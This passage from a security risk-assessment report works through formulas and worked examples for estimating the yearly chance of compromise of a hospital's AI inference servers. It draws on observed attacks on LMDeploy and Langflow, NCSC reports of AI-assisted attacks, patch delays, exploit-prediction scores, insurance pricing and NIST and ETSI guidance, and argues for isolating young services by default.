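Suppose d is 10 days and a is 0.02, or one attack every 50 days on average. One usable flaw a year would then lead to 0.2 successful attacks a year on average, and the chance of a compromise would be about 18%. The assessor doesn't know L for either kind of service, and is much less sure of it for the young one.

| Service | L | a | Yearly chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
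| Mature | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.02 | about 4% to 8% |
| Young | 0.5 to 10 | 0.02 | about 10% to 86% |
| Young, isolated | 0.5 to 10 | 0.001 | about 0.5% to 10% |

In the last row, isolation lets through only one attack every 1,000 days. This reduces a by a factor of 20. The assessor's highest value for L is also 20 times the lowest, so the worst case for the isolated service is the same as the best case for the open one. Isolation therefore helps the hospital at least as much as learning that L was at the bottom of its range, and the hospital can isolate the service without finding any flaws.

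### Why the width matters more than the midpoint

Managers often ask for one number, but the midpoint depends on how it is calculated, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one method. Averaging the two chances, 10% and 86%, gives 48%. Averaging the two flaw counts, 0.5 and 10, gives 5.25 flaws and a chance of 65%. The geometric mean of the counts is about 2.2 flaws, which gives a chance of 36%.

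If the managers will accept a chance of up to 20%, the young service meets that limit only if L is below about 1.1, so reporting "48%" would make the decision look clearer than it is. More testing could show that L is above 1.1, but it could hardly show that L is below 1.1, because the estimators of undiscovered flaws can't put an upper limit on what remains. Isolating the service brings the whole range under 20%, so the managers can then approve it without knowing L.

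A small flaw count is one reason to use a wide range. Suppose a young server had two usable flaws in its first year, and somebody recorded both. Even if such flaws arrive at a steady average rate, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 0.24 to 7.2 a year. With the same d and a, the chance of compromise could be anywhere from 5% to 76%.

The same calculation suggests a wider range for the mature service. Six usable flaws in 20 years would support a rate between 0.11 and 0.65 a year, and a chance between 2% and 12%. The rate may also change, as it did for Firefox in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn. Few of those would be usable against any one hospital, but a range of 4% to 8% is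 probably too narrow for old software.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats flaws as independent, although AI tools often share code. If the hospital runs two services that each have an 8% chance of compromise, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing at least one is about 15%. If the same flaw is behind both risks, the chance is 8%, but the hospital then loses both services at once.

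It also misses attacks that combine flaws, like the pair Microsoft suspected in the LiteLLM break-in. An assessor who examined each flaw alone might not have counted either as usable by a stranger. An intruder who takes over the gateway can also attack the inference server from inside the network, where *a* may be far higher than 0.001.

The size of the harm needs a separate estimate. An 8% chance of losing $5 million costs $400,000 a year on average, while an 86% chance of losing $20,000 on a test machine costs about $17,000. The mature service could easily have the higher expected loss if it holds the patient records.

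The formula covers only breaches that begin with a software flaw. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. The other 69% began some other way, such as with a stolen password. The share from vulnerabilities could rise because other kinds of breach declined, so the increase doesn't by itself mean that attacks through flaws became more frequent.

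### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Some of the best evidence about a and d for AI tools comes from Sysdig, which runs decoy servers. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, of the same kind as MLflow's. The server would fetch an image from any address in a user's request, even an internal one. An attacker spent eight minutes using the flaw on a decoy to look for cloud keys and databases.

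That attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. No public exploit existed, but the advisory named the faulty function and the missing check, and Sysdig thinks those details were enough to build one.

The interval between disclosure and attack depends heavily on which disclosure is counted. LMDeploy's developers posted a notice on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. The US vulnerability database had an entry 30 hours before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count from the project's notice because such notices are hard to search for. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack came less than 13 hours after "public disclosure", although the same article dates the developers' advisory to the previous week.

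Sysdig also set up its LMDeploy decoy only after GitHub published the advisory, so the decoy couldn't have recorded an earlier attack. The true delay could therefore have been shorter than the delay measured with the decoy, or several times longer if attackers had been reading the project's own page.

In March, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, about 20 hours after the advisory, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The flaw let a stranger run code with one request. Attacks came from six internet addresses within 48 hours, but there may have been only two attackers, because Sysdig thinks four of the addresses probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. One attacker was copying credentials about 25 hours after the advisory.

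These cases show that a hospital can't rely on a tool's unpopularity to protect it from attack. LMDeploy had 7,798 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, and Langflow had more than 145,000, yet attackers tried to exploit each within a day of its main advisory.

Setting *a* close to 1 for every disclosed flaw would still be wrong. An operator with many decoys will see a first attack sooner than the owner of one server. If each of 20 decoys had a 2% chance of attack on a given day, at least one would be attacked on about a third of days. Sysdig is also unlikely to publish an article about a flaw that attackers ignored.

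Sysdig gives a median of about 20 days for organisations to install fixes, which can be used for d. Doubling d from 10 to 20 in the worked estimate raises the young service's range to between 18% and 98%. Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs and reports that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. A fall is believable, but the comparison exaggerates it because a flaw disclosed in December 2024 had been public for only about 15 months by March 2026, too short a time to show a 771-day delay.

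### Before and after disclosure

The worked estimate uses one value of a for the whole time a flaw is open, but the chance of attack probably jumps when the flaw becomes public. Even so, Jones (2026), of the security company Darktrace, warns that exploitation often begins before a flaw has a CVE number or an advisory.

The assessor can split the calculation at disclosure to allow for this. Suppose a few attackers know of a flaw for 300 days before disclosure, with a daily chance of 0.0001 that one of them successfully uses it against the hospital. After disclosure, the chance is 0.02 a day for 10 days. On average, the flaw adds 0.03 successful attacks before disclosure and 0.2 after it. If the hospital installs the fix within a day of disclosure, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.05.

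Faster fixes can't reduce the remaining 0.03, which comes from the period before defenders knew about the flaw. Isolation reduces the risk both before and after disclosure. But the split between the two depends on invented numbers, and if the flaw stayed secret for several years or the attacker were more determined, most of the risk could come before disclosure.

Faster patching can also disrupt services. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions recent US outages that seem to have come partly from widespread patching. The hospital can sometimes shorten d without an update by switching off the affected feature. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggested disabling image requests or stripping out the links, and limiting which addresses the server could contact. Setting such limits in advance would have given a hospital some protection even before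 the advisory.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

An assessor also has to ask how long an estimate of a will stay valid. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine programs that security testers built for authorised work with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

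These programs search a target quickly and thoroughly and cost little to run. Johnson reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a program built its database queries.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, so an assessor can't say whether *a* should go up by a tenth or tenfold. Some AI-assisted attacks may also replace attacks people would have carried out by hand, so the total, which is what matters to the hospital, may rise by less than the number of AI-assisted attacks. Two earlier reports also suggest caution about the total. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks hadn't risen in line with the record number of patches. On 3 November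 officials said much the same about exploitation. The later warning may be based on newer reports or refer to something different.

Since nobody has published the number, the assessor should try several values. Doubling a to 0.04 has the same effect as doubling d. The young service's range becomes 18% to 98%, and the mature service's range becomes about 8% to 15%.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, the attacks were noisy enough to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The NCSC had earlier forecast this pattern, with AI increasing attacks on systems that lacked the latest fixes. The rise is therefore much better evidence about known flaws than about unknown ones.

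A test announced a week later is more relevant to unknown flaws. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* concerns a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built without planting any flaws for an attacker to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke through the network in all twelve attempts at a median cost of $168.

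No security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the model's usual safeguards. The result can't give a value of *a* for a real hospital, but it shows that finding an unplanned way into a network now takes little effort for anyone with such a model. The NCSC expects openly available models to have similar ability during 2027, and says a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

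### Severity scores and lists of exploited flaws

A ready-made severity score could stand in for the uncertain L, but it may not predict how soon attackers will act. LMDeploy's flaw scored 7.5, below the threshold for "critical", while Langflow's flaw was critical. Yet attackers reached the LMDeploy decoy sooner, counting from each flaw's main advisory. Two cases are too few to show that severity scores are useless for predicting attacks, but a hospital that urgently fixed only critical flaws would have left LMDeploy's for later.

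Sysdig argues that the LMDeploy flaw could be more useful to an attacker than many flaws that allow code execution, because AI servers often have broad access to cloud accounts. The hospital can check whether its own server has such access, which would help more than the general score. Neither the score nor the check helps with a flaw that nobody has found.

Exploit-prediction scores estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, which is more useful to know than how severe it is. The best known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. It uses records of past attacks and the features of each published CVE to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. A hospital with 200 outstanding fixes could sensibly use these scores to decide which to install first.

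Putting an EPSS score into the formula would be a mistake, though, because the score concerns attacks on anyone its data sources cover, not on this hospital. A daily chance of 2% adds up to about 45% over 30 days, but an EPSS score of 45% is not good support for a = 0.02. The score may also be too low for tools that few defenders monitor. Sysdig saw the attack on LMDeploy because it had just set up a decoy for that one program. An unknown flaw has no EPSS score because it has no CVE.

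CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is more certain but slower. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* dates the Langflow entry to 25 March, a week after the first attack that Sysdig recorded. A hospital that waited for the entry would have left a reachable server exposed for that week. The LMDeploy flaw wasn't in the catalogue when Sysdig published its account, but Sysdig published on the day of the attack, so the absence shows little about the catalogue's usual delay.

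An empty entry in any of these lists therefore shouldn't lower *L*. At best, the lists help the hospital estimate *a* for published flaws.

### Borrowing a rate from similar software

An assessor can also borrow the flaw rate of similar products, and this is the only common shortcut that gives a value of L for unknown flaws. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have a standard way to combine such a rate with a product's own short record. They take a weighted average,

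Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate of similar products, where Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of years of records. The value of k is large when a product's own results vary a lot by chance from year to year, and small when products really differ from one another. Suppose an inference server has had no usable flaws in two years, similar servers average four a year, and k is 6. Z is then 25%, and the estimate is three flaws a year, only one fewer than the average for similar servers. With 20 years of records, Z would be 77%.

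This sensibly avoids treating a blank record as evidence that a product has no flaws. But actuaries normally estimate k from many comparable products, and few such records exist for AI tools. The average also counts only flaws that people found and could exploit, so it depends on how hard they searched. If the four flaws a year came mostly from one popular server, the average may be misleading for an obscure one. The assessor should at least show the lowest and highest rates among the similar products beside the average.

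### How an insurer might price the service

An insurer that covers the hospital has to set a price even when the data are poor. Insurers seldom publish their pricing models, so it is hard to tell how any of them prices AI infrastructure. In general, insurers estimate the average yearly loss and add a margin for costs and uncertainty.

If a compromise costs $1 million, the average yearly loss would be about $40,000 to $80,000 for the mature service and between $95,000 and $865,000 for the young one. A policy priced at $480,000 a year, the midpoint of the young service's range, would be far too expensive for a hospital at the bottom of that range and far too cheap for one at the top. If hospitals have some idea of their own risk, only the risky ones will buy the policy, and the insurer will lose money.

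An insurer can respond by limiting what it pays, excluding some kinds of loss, or covering only customers who meet certain conditions. Requiring isolation would be valuable because it brings the average loss down to between $5,000 and $95,000. An insurer can't count a server's unknown flaws, but it can check from outside whether the server is on the open internet.

Spreading the risk over many customers also works less well than usual. A fire at one hospital doesn't normally spread to another, but a tampered LiteLLM package could lead to claims from hundreds of customers on the same day. The insurer therefore has to hold more money in reserve than it would need to cover the average loss.

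Better loss records would help, but they would still omit unnoticed break-ins, such as quiet thefts of keys. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). In November, NIST still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that an AI service is safe. It may reflect a low payment limit, broad exclusions or competition for customers.

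### What NIST and ETSI ask for

An assessor can use two recent documents to structure this work. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). This voluntary profile builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use, and suggests what to consider for AI in each part.

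According to NIST, the draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It also follows the framework's six functions, including identifying risks, protecting systems and recovering from incidents (KPMG, 2026). An assessor using it would look at the hospital's whole security programme. The rise in AI-assisted attacks would come under the third area, even if the hospital ran no AI of its own.

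The European standard EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is closer to a specification. The standards body ETSI adopted it in December 2025. It sets baseline requirements under 13 principles, arranged by stages in a system's life from design to disposal, and indicates who is mainly responsible for each. The principles include evaluating threats, securing infrastructure and the supply chain, testing, and maintaining updates. A companion document covers how to check whether a system conforms.

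ETSI's standard is not designed for academics who build AI systems purely for research and won't deploy them. That limit depends on how people use a system, so if the hospital puts a research tool into service, it can't treat its deployment as outside the standard just because the tool was built for research.

The NIST draft is more useful to the hospital for deciding what to prioritise, and the ETSI standard for deciding what to demand from suppliers and who must do it. Neither provides a flaw rate, so an assessor could follow both carefully and still not know whether L is 0.5 or 10. The work they describe on updates and infrastructure should, however, help the hospital to measure d and reduce a.

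The estimate then has to reach the people who make decisions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft written for NIST, recommends feeding technology risks from a register into an organisation's overall picture of risk. Many registers have one box for likelihood. If the assessor writes "medium" in it for a range of 10% to 86%, managers can't see how uncertain the estimate is, so the entry should include both ends of the range and the assumptions behind them.

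### The case for a cautious default

One response to so wide a range is to treat young, thinly tested software as dangerous until there is evidence to the contrary. The main argument is that overestimating the number of flaws usually does less harm than underestimating it. If the hospital isolates a server that turns out to have few flaws, it loses some money and convenience. If it opens a server that turns out to have many, it may expose patients' records, and no later fix can make them private again.

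In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gave similar advice about AI agents, urging organisations not to rush into using them (Doyle, 2026, *NCSC warns organisations not to rush into agentic AI*).

Many developers and doctors would object that such a default blocks useful tools. A new project needs users to build a long record, but it can't get them if every hospital demands that record first. Blocking a new project may not make the hospital safer, either. Doctors who can't use the hospital's own model may paste patients' details into personal chatbot accounts, and the assessor's estimate for the server won't include that risk.

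The objection also applies to rules that accept documents as proof. A supplier with a sales department can buy a narrow penetration test, write a security policy and fill in a checklist, while two volunteers with better code may have none of these. If the hospital buys whichever product has more paperwork, suppliers will produce more of it, and L may stay the same.

Both points are good reasons not to ban untested services, but they are much weaker reasons not to isolate them first by default. Suppose the young service saves the hospital $200,000 a year, a compromise would cost $1 million, and isolation costs $50,000 a year, including the inconvenience to doctors. The open service would leave the hospital somewhere between $105,000 better off and $665,000 worse off on average, depending on L. The isolated one would leave it between $55,000 and $145,000 better off across the whole range of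 L, while banning the service would gain nothing.

With these figures, isolation keeps the service worthwhile at the top of the range only if a compromise would cost less than about $1.6 million. If it would cost more, the managers would have reason to keep patients' data out of the service, or to wait.

The hospital can avoid rewarding paperwork by asking for measurements that correspond to the inputs. Staff can check how long the last five security fixes took to install, which gives d, and test whether the server answers from outside or from an ordinary office computer, which bears on a. A volunteer project can do as well on both as a large company's product, because they measure the hospital's installation rather than the supplier's documents.

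The same default should apply to old software that strangers can reach, since its flaw rate is less certain than it once seemed. Approval for an isolated service should have an end date. Given the NCSC's expectation for 2027, six months would be a reasonable first term. The review should come earlier if the hospital connects the service to new data or staff start taking more than a day to install urgent fixes.
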